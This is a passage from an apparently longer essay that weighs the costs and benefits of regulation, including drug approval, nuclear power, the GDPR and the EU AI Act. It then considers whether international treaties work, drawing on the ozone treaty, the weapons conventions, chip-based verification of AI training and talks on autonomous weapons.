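An agency that can act quickly can also make mistakes quickly. It may allow a harmful product, as American officials did with leaded petrol, or block a beneficial one. In Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, enforcing safety when the risk is low mostly delays useful work.

Suppose companies develop 100 new drugs, of which 80 would help patients and 20 would harm them. The regulator can't perfectly distinguish the helpful drugs from the harmful ones, and has to choose between two tests.

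| | Helpful drugs approved | Harmful drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient test** | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| **Strict test** | 56 of 80 | 2 of 20 |

The strict test rejects 8 more harmful drugs but also 20 more helpful ones. If each helpful drug would save 100 lives, rejecting them loses 2,000 lives, so the strict test is better only if a harmful drug would kill more than 250 people on average. A larger clinical trial could reduce both kinds of mistake, but it takes longer, and patients go without the drug in the meantime.

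Officials have a reason to prefer the strict test even when it leads to more deaths. If a drug they approved kills someone, the victim can be identified and Congress may hold a hearing, but when a patient dies because a drug doesn't exist, the death is attributed only to the disease. People do sometimes campaign for blocked products. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, to demand faster decisions. But they knew which drugs they were waiting for, and nobody can campaign for a drug that was never invented. Dickinson worries that technology law can similarly push innovation into lightly regulated fields, whether or not those are the most fruitful.

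But the harm from a permitted product can be just as hard to see, and with leaded petrol it was. Officials are most likely to be too strict where a bad product kills quickly and the deaths are easy to trace to it, as with some drugs.

### New drugs after 1962

The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. The FDA had kept it off the American market under existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. The scandal still helped to pass the 1962 drug amendments, which had begun as an attempt to stop people wasting money on new drugs that didn't work. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the FDA's 180-day deadline for a decision.

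Sam Peltzman, who later revised Stigler's theory of capture, tried to measure the losses this had caused. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he counted drugs containing a chemical that no company had sold before. An average of 41.5 a year appeared between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

The number of new drugs a year had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, so the averages alone are weak evidence of their effect. Peltzman therefore modelled how many new drugs companies introduced, given the size of the market and the number of drugs they had already developed. The model closely matched the earlier ups and downs and predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. It rests on only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain also suggests that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs. America introduced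 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

Patients lost nothing if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked at whether the pre-1962 drugs had been. He reasoned that doctors misled by exaggerated advertising would stop prescribing a drug once they had seen how it worked, but sales of the pre-1962 drugs held up well. He also looked at hospitals, whose expert committees should have been harder to mislead. New drugs from 1960–62 took 14 per cent of ordinary sales in their categories after a year, but less than 6 per cent of hospital sales. Three years later the hospitals' figure had doubled to nearly 12 per cent, so the committees had apparently been slower to accept the drugs, not better at judging them.

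One of his tests came out better for the amendments. The American Medical Association's reviews gave him grounds to class 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful or poor value, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought this difference too uncertain to rely on, and concluded that his data would have looked much the same if the government had simply set a quota on new drugs. He put the yearly effects at:

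- 300 to 400 million dollars in lost benefits from drugs that never appeared
- about 50 million in higher prices, because older drugs had fewer competitors
- a saving on ineffective drugs of at most 139 million, or 56 million if doctors gradually gave them up

The net loss was like a 5 to 10 per cent tax on the 5 billion dollars Americans spent on drugs each year.

The weak point is the assumption that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. Many patients get better anyway, and their doctors may credit the drug, which is why researchers use controlled trials. The National Academy of Sciences was already reviewing the older drugs when Peltzman wrote, and by 1984 the FDA had used its findings to judge 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That is far more waste than Peltzman's tests suggest, though the review covered many products he had left out. His estimates concern new chemicals,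 but companies had also been launching about 300 other new products a year, mostly combinations of existing drugs. Their number fell by two-thirds after 1962. Peltzman counted no saving from this decline, though he acknowledged that the Association was very critical of the combinations.

His estimate also leaves out drug safety, which he treated separately. He thought including it would make the loss larger. An essay published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the policy world's reception of such studies "exceedingly chilly", but admits there is no obvious way to tell whether the FDA is too quick to approve drugs or too quick to reject them.

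A later working paper, *Peltzman Revisited*, uses two recent changes to measure the costs of drug regulation. After Congress renewed the law on generic drug fees in 2017 and barriers to entry fell, more manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped. This discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more from the competition than they lost. The paper also finds that the fast approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines had been through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so this finding is good evidence for faster approval but gives little support to dropping the proof of effectiveness that Congress required in 1962.

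### Nuclear power stations

Safety rules get much of the blame for the cost of nuclear power. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, although planners generally expect them to fall as builders gain experience.

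Indirect costs, such as engineers' design work, supervisors' salaries and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the rise between 1976 and 1987. A government database from 1988 lists many causes for this, including new safety rules, constant redesign to meet them, and low morale among workers, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated each cause's share of the cost increase by modelling one part of the nuclear plant in detail. They modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

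| Cause of the rise in the containment building's cost | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Safety supervision and quality control that interrupted work on site | 30% |
| Research, redesign and new procedures, partly for safety | 30% |
| Other declines in builders' performance | 40% |

The 30 per cent in the top row is the share of the containment building's extra cost that safety rules caused. The building's direct costs made up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole plant. Even for this building, 30 per cent is probably too low, because the middle row includes some slower work that resulted from stricter quality standards. That row also includes a new cooling system that needs less help from operators in an emergency but requires a steel shell five times as thick. If the whole row counted as safety, the share would be 60 per cent.

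A good deal of the cost still had causes other than safety regulation. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing tools and materials accounted for 27 per cent of unproductive time. Other countries have also controlled costs better. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research finding that costs fell in France when one firm built several plants of the same model, and stayed stable in Japan between 1980 and 2011.

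How often the rules changed may have mattered as much as how strict they were. The Cato Institute describes builders who had to redo finished work because the standards had risen. A thicker wall costs much less if the builders know about it before they pour the concrete. The Institute also notes that some of the rules responded to real accidents, such as a 1975 fire that burned a room full of cables at a plant in Alabama, and that nobody knows whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost. To find out, researchers would have to estimate how many accidents the rules prevented and how many people died from the smoke of coal-fired power stations that a cheaper nuclear industry would have replaced.

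### Apps and the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to see and delete the data that companies hold about them, limits what companies may do with that data, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent.

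The apps that vanished had only 3.3 per cent of total usage, so few people missed them. The apps that never appeared may be a bigger loss, because the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently can't predict very well which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages half of new apps will stop many good ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

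Their claim about the vanished apps has not held up well. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was then removing old and low-quality apps on a larger scale than ever before. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which also has paying users in Europe, had no similar drop.

Janßen and colleagues respond to the general worry about other causes with evidence that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter. But Google was also removing apps that took sensitive data without a privacy policy, which could have produced the same pattern. They also compared developers in different countries. Those in the EU lost 42.1 per cent of their apps in the following year, while those in six countries outside it lost between 37.7 and 50 per cent. Janßen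 and colleagues infer that the law affected developers worldwide, but the figures would look the same if it had affected none of them.

The evidence about new apps is stronger, because their number also halved in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out can't explain the fall. The market may also have been maturing, and without a control group nobody can say how much that contributed. A survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already given up.

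*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) measured one benefit of the law by comparing 294 online publishers, some subject to it and some not. Tracking increased in both groups, but the law left each publisher with about four fewer trackers than it would otherwise have had, a reduction of 14.79 per cent. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reports that by the law's second year European firms were storing 26 per cent less data on Microsoft's cloud service, relative to American firms. Several other studies in his review found that websites cut their use of outside technology companies in May 2018 but returned to the old level within months. Companies had already paid their legal costs by the time regulators first fined the online advertising industry, at the end of 2020, and this delay probably made the law less useful.

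The benefit is hard to price. Polish students surveyed before the law took effect valued four of its rights at a total of 6.50 euros a month. If all 450 million people in the EU agreed with them, the law would be worth 35 billion euros a year, enough to justify losing many apps. But the Polish students weren't spending real money, and Norwegian students surveyed each year from 2018 to 2020 didn't come to feel more in control of their data.

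### Forecasts and bills

Companies often warn that a proposed rule will be ruinously expensive, and regulators publish forecasts of their own. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared such forecasts with later measurements for 25 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

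Some of the overestimates that supporters of regulation like to quote occurred because the rules achieved less than expected. Suppose a regulator expects factories to remove 100 tonnes of a pollutant at 10 per tonne, for a total of 1,000. Some factories ignore the rule, and the others remove only 70 tonnes, for 700. The forecast of total cost was 43 per cent too high, but the cost per tonne was exactly as expected, and the factories removed 30 per cent less pollution than planned. Harrington and colleagues found that errors of this kind explained many of the overestimates. Forecasts of unit cost for environmental and workplace rules were too low about as often as they were too high.

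Taxes and tradable permits were the exception, since forecasters consistently overestimated their cost per tonne. Harrington and colleagues attribute this largely to unforeseen inventions. A company that may choose its own method has a reason to look for a cheaper one, and can also benefit from luck, as power stations did when western coal became cheap. Legal Planet (2022), an environmental law blog, similarly concludes from the Environmental Protection Agency's second look at its limits on mercury from power stations that flexible rules tend to cost less and work better when circumstances change unexpectedly.

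Forecasts of benefits have been no more reliable. The research group Resources for the Future carried out 34 reviews of past environmental rules, and the Cato Institute has summarised the findings. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules or requirements by at least a quarter, underestimated those of 6, and been roughly right about the other 6.

All these comparisons count only the direct costs of compliance. They leave out the drugs and apps that companies never develop because of a rule, so a rule can cost less to comply with than forecast and still be very expensive.

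### Small firms and the AI Act

Some compliance costs are nearly the same for every firm, however much it sells. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, for example, it estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system, costing about 170,000 euros, would spend 6,000 to 7,000 euros meeting the requirements and another 3,000 to 7,500 on verification. Together these would add 5 to 9 per cent to the system's cost. A business using the system would spend an estimated 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight.

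Those figures leave out the largest fixed cost. The Act also requires suppliers to have a quality management system, which means written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping. In the study that supported the Commission's proposal, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with no existing system would pay 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and 71,400 a year to maintain it. At the lower set-up cost, that is 550,000 euros over five years, or 110,000 a year. The table shows the effect on three companies that each make a 10 per cent profit on sales.

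| Yearly sales | Yearly profit before | Yearly profit after | Price rise needed to restore profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €100,000 | −€10,000 | 11% |
| €10 million | €1 million | €890,000 | 1.1% |
| €1 billion | €100 million | €99.89 million | 0.011% |

If the three compete for the same customers, the smallest can't raise its prices by 11 per cent and will probably leave the market. The cost barely affects the largest, which may pick up those customers and so has a reason to support the rule.

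In practice the cost varies between companies. A large company has more products to document, and a maker of medical devices, whatever its size, will already have most of a quality management system. The Act also lets the very smallest companies use a simplified version of that system. Enforcement can also fall more heavily on large companies. According to Johnson, the seven largest GDPR fines by September 2022 had all gone to Amazon, Meta and Google, and most of the others were for 10,000 euros or less.

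Johnson's review finds that the GDPR hurt smaller firms more than larger ones. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) reports that the regulation may also have concentrated web tracking among fewer, larger companies. Fixed costs may not be the main reason, since a website that has to use fewer trackers will probably keep the best-known ones.

The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act was meant to reduce the regulatory burden, but it mainly postpones the requirements for high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the requirements themselves are excessive.

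Postponement alone is worth little to a company that has to set up a quality management system. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, delaying the initial 193,000 euros of spending by 16 months gains the company about 12,000 euros, and it saves around 95,000 euros in maintenance over those months. After that, its yearly bill is the same as it would have been without the delay, and a company with sales of 1 million euros still makes a loss.

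The delay may do more good than this if it gives the standards bodies time to finish. A company with a clear standard to follow doesn't have to pay consultants to guess what the law requires, or rebuild its product when the guess is wrong, as the nuclear builders had to. But the delay leaves job applicants without the Act's protections until December 2027, and someone rejected by a faulty program in the meantime may never find out why.

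## Whether rules hold across borders

A government that accepts the cost of a rule also has to consider companies abroad that don't bear it. Suppose a border runs down the middle of the lake, with one fish farm on each side. Each government can order only its own farm to filter, and each country gains 1 by letting its farm pollute, whatever the other country does. The governments are then in the same kind of multipolar trap as the farm owners were.

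No authority has the power over states that a regulator has over farms. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most frontier AI developers. States that want to restrain one another therefore rely on treaties, which bind only the states that agree to them.

### What the record of treaties shows

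In 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the first systematic review of quantitative research on whether treaties work, by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

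Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

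Trade treaties may do better because each side can retaliate. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has an interest in the others' compliance. If one country raises a tariff, the country it hurts can raise one in return. Other countries can't retaliate in kind against a government that tortures its own citizens, because they lose nothing from the torture and would gain nothing by torturing their own citizens.

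The lack of a measurable effect doesn't prove that the other treaties failed, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may not have studied many of them well enough. Their method also favours subjects with plenty of data. To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, they converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). For example, a treaty that cut pollution by 20 per cent with a standard error of 15 would score 1.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A treaty that raised trade by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 would score 4, although its effect is a tenth of the size.

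A harder problem is that states choose which treaties to join. If mostly peaceful countries sign a peace treaty, its members will be more peaceful than other countries even if the treaty changes nothing. Political scientists debated this problem over a commitment by International Monetary Fund members not to restrict certain payments. Jana von Stein argued that the commitment mainly screened out countries that wouldn't have kept it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can both screen countries and constrain them, so evidence of screening doesn't show that the treaty has no effect. The same doubt applies to the finding on enforcement, since governments accept penalties most readily in treaties they already intend to keep.

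Trends over time can also mislead. *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) warns that ratification and human rights scores both change slowly from year to year, which can make a treaty look effective when it isn't. When nearly every country has joined a treaty, as with the Convention on the Rights of the Child, researchers have few non-members to compare with members. This weakens the review's most striking result, that the convention is associated with more child labour.

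A better comparison group can change the estimate of a treaty's effect. Early studies found that a 1985 protocol on sulphur dioxide had no effect in Europe and North America. A later analysis built a more closely matched comparison group for the countries that ratified it, and found that their emissions were 22 per cent lower than that group's after ten years.

### The ozone treaty

CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. A first treaty, signed in Vienna in 1985, provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. The lack of limits disappointed many people, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. Then scientists discovered the ozone hole over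 Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs.

Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, DuPont told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive. But the industry already preferred a worldwide limit to a purely American one, which would not have bound foreign rivals. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes existed for some uses. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop others, and patents on substitutes more than doubled.

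The United States also had unusually little reason to wait for others. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the country benefits of about 3.6 trillion dollars, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of 21 billion. By that estimate, the country would still have gained about 1.4 trillion if it had cut its CFCs alone.

Poorer countries had less to gain, since they wanted cheap refrigerators and had done little of the damage. The treaty gave them three reasons to join:

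- *More time.* Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay the cuts by ten years.
- *Limits on trade with outsiders.* According to ECOLEX's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members a year after the treaty took effect. Bans on exports to non-members followed in 1993.
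- *Money.* In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The trade limits became stronger as the treaty grew. In an invented example, a country saves 30 units a year by staying outside and loses 1 for every member that refuses to trade with it. With 20 members, it is 10 units better off outside, but with 50, it is 20 worse off. Early members therefore need other reasons to join, and later ones join because the others have. To ensure a large enough initial membership, the negotiators had the treaty take effect only once at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

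The treaty also lets members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. Members soon replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest. Every country has now joined, and the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says the ozone layer is expected to recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

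Because there are no non-members to compare with members, researchers have to use models to estimate the treaty's effect. E&E News describes a model in which, without the treaty, CFC emissions keep growing by about 3 per cent a year and the ozone layer collapses in the 2040s. That overstates the treaty's effect, because the United States, at least, had good reason to cut its emissions anyway.

### Illegal CFC-11 and how scientists traced it

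Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and by 2006 they were reporting almost none of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. But in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that its concentration in the air had been falling more slowly since 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, though changes in air circulation could account for up to half of that. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 was now arriving together with other industrial gases, which pointed to eastern Asia.

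The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers in 2018, and 18 companies told it they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matt Rigby and other atmospheric scientists combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind, and traced an increase in CFC-11 emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese officials inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their pre-2012 level. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, report a lasting fall in emissions of another banned gas.

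Publicity was enough, and no country had to punish China. Perhaps this was because small companies were doing the cheating, in breach of Chinese law, and the government had little reason to defend them. The episode doesn't show what would have happened if the government itself had been cheating.

It also depended on having monitoring stations downwind. Much of the world has little monitoring, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, they couldn't agree on arrangements for new stations. The atmosphere also contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. The members discussed this and decided to encourage voluntary data sharing.

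The fund's support has also become less generous. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) cites an expert estimate that developing countries would need $1.23 to $1.69 billion for 2027–29, but the members agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

The treaty also has a loophole for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals. Its drafters assumed that only 0.5 per cent of these would escape, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) show in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the exemption is delaying the ozone layer's recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these emissions and spacecraft debris could delay it by up to ten years.

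### Germs and nerve gas

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was secretly expanding its weapons programme by the time it took effect. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists believed them. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

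Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that countries could use the existing convention to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but that consensus on any new duty would probably be difficult.

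The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors, who also visit civilian chemical plants. They verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The treaty has worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its air force used sarin again in 2017. A Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy in England in 2018, months after Russia had supposedly destroyed its last stocks. Members can demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but none has done so.

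Inspections do not explain all of the convention's success. The United States had decided in the 1980s, before the convention existed, to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so some of the success is the screening that von Stein described. Chemical weapons are also easier to inspect than biological ones, because an army needs tonnes of nerve gas, whereas a laboratory can destroy its anthrax before an inspection and grow more from a hidden vial.

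### What inspectors could count in AI

Training a frontier AI model is hard to hide, like large-scale nerve gas production, because it takes a great many specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. The finished model is easier to hide, like anthrax, because it is a file that somebody can copy and carry out of the building.

| | What inspectors could count | What a country can use instead |
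|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Gas in the air, even from another country | Other gases, at modest cost |
| Chemical weapons | Tonnes of chemicals and the plants that make them | Other weapons |
| Biological weapons | Very little | Other weapons |
| Training of frontier AI | Chips, electricity and computation | Weaker AI |
| Copies of a finished model | Almost nothing | Weaker AI |

Chips would be the easiest to count. Most of the advanced ones come from a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips, each with a tamper-proof record of its computations, and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. A randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of not being one of the 10,000, so if inspectors check 300, the chance of missing the violation is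 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that chips can keep such records, which would require new technology, and it covers only declared chips. As training methods improve, fewer hidden chips will be enough to train a dangerous model. An agreement based on chips would therefore delay such a model, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly the methods spread.

The United States and China would have to join first, because their companies train nearly all of the most capable models. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan matter because they supply chips and the machines that make them. This group is small, which may help. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer countries, perhaps fewer than five, seemed to have more effect. If members sold advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspections, others could join later for the same reason they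 joined the ozone treaty. American limits on chip exports haven't worked this way, because a Chinese company can't get the chips by agreeing to safety inspections.

The lack of a substitute is a bigger obstacle. A country that gave up CFCs still had refrigerators, but one that gives up a more capable AI has to use a weaker one, and the more other countries hold back, the more it could gain by cheating. America's calculation about CFCs might still partly apply. Caution is worthwhile whatever rivals do if the main danger from a new model is an accident that would hurt the country that built it, but not if the main danger is defeat by a rival with better AI.

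### Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running international talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

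The decision gives experts a mandate and a deadline for drafting rules, but leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant. The experts still have to agree on how much human control a weapon needs and how to verify it. A drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step.

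The 100 countries could leave the consensus forum and write their own treaty, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. That treaty banned the mines outright, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Even countries that believed in a ban find it hard to keep when a dangerous neighbour has not accepted it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

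### Foreign rivals and exported rules

Without a treaty, each government has to decide whether to regulate alone. Opponents say regulating alone gives the lead to foreign rivals, who will build the same technology with less care, so the country loses the industry and any influence over the technology's safety.

How much a rule shortens a country's lead depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose one country's developers are 6 months ahead of their foreign rivals. A rule that adds 2 months of testing before each release leaves them 4 months ahead, however long it stays in force. A rule that slows their research by a tenth shortens the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminates it in 5 years. Developers now use their newest models to do research, so a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model could also shrink the lead year after year.

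Older industries have mostly not moved abroad to escape strict rules. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence on whether such rules drive business abroad, and found small effects compared with influences such as transport costs and the availability of workers. AI companies may be able to move more easily than steelworks, but they also need power stations, data centres and staff willing to relocate. The argument also assumes that rivals won't respond to restraint, but in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the AI race, they slow down too if one company convincingly commits to doing so.

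The law professor Anu Bradford is more optimistic, arguing in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that a large market can export its rules without a treaty, because foreign companies want to sell there and often find it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere. When the EU required phones to have a standard charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide.

Companies will apply a strict market's rule everywhere only if making a separate version for that market would cost more. Making two kinds of iPhone would have been expensive, but software companies can vary their products cheaply. TikTok's commitment to withdraw its rewards for watching videos, for example, applied only in the EU. Companies may therefore follow a rule about a feed or a chatbot's answers only where it is law. They are likely to follow a rule about how they train their models everywhere, because training a second frontier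 model just for Europe would be very expensive. Some duties in the EU's AI Act apply to training.

A company can also leave the European market. If a fifth of its worldwide profit comes from Europe, it will accept rules that cost it up to that much, but if they cost more, it does better to stop selling there. A military laboratory has no European customers to lose, so Europe's market gives it no reason to follow Europe's rules.
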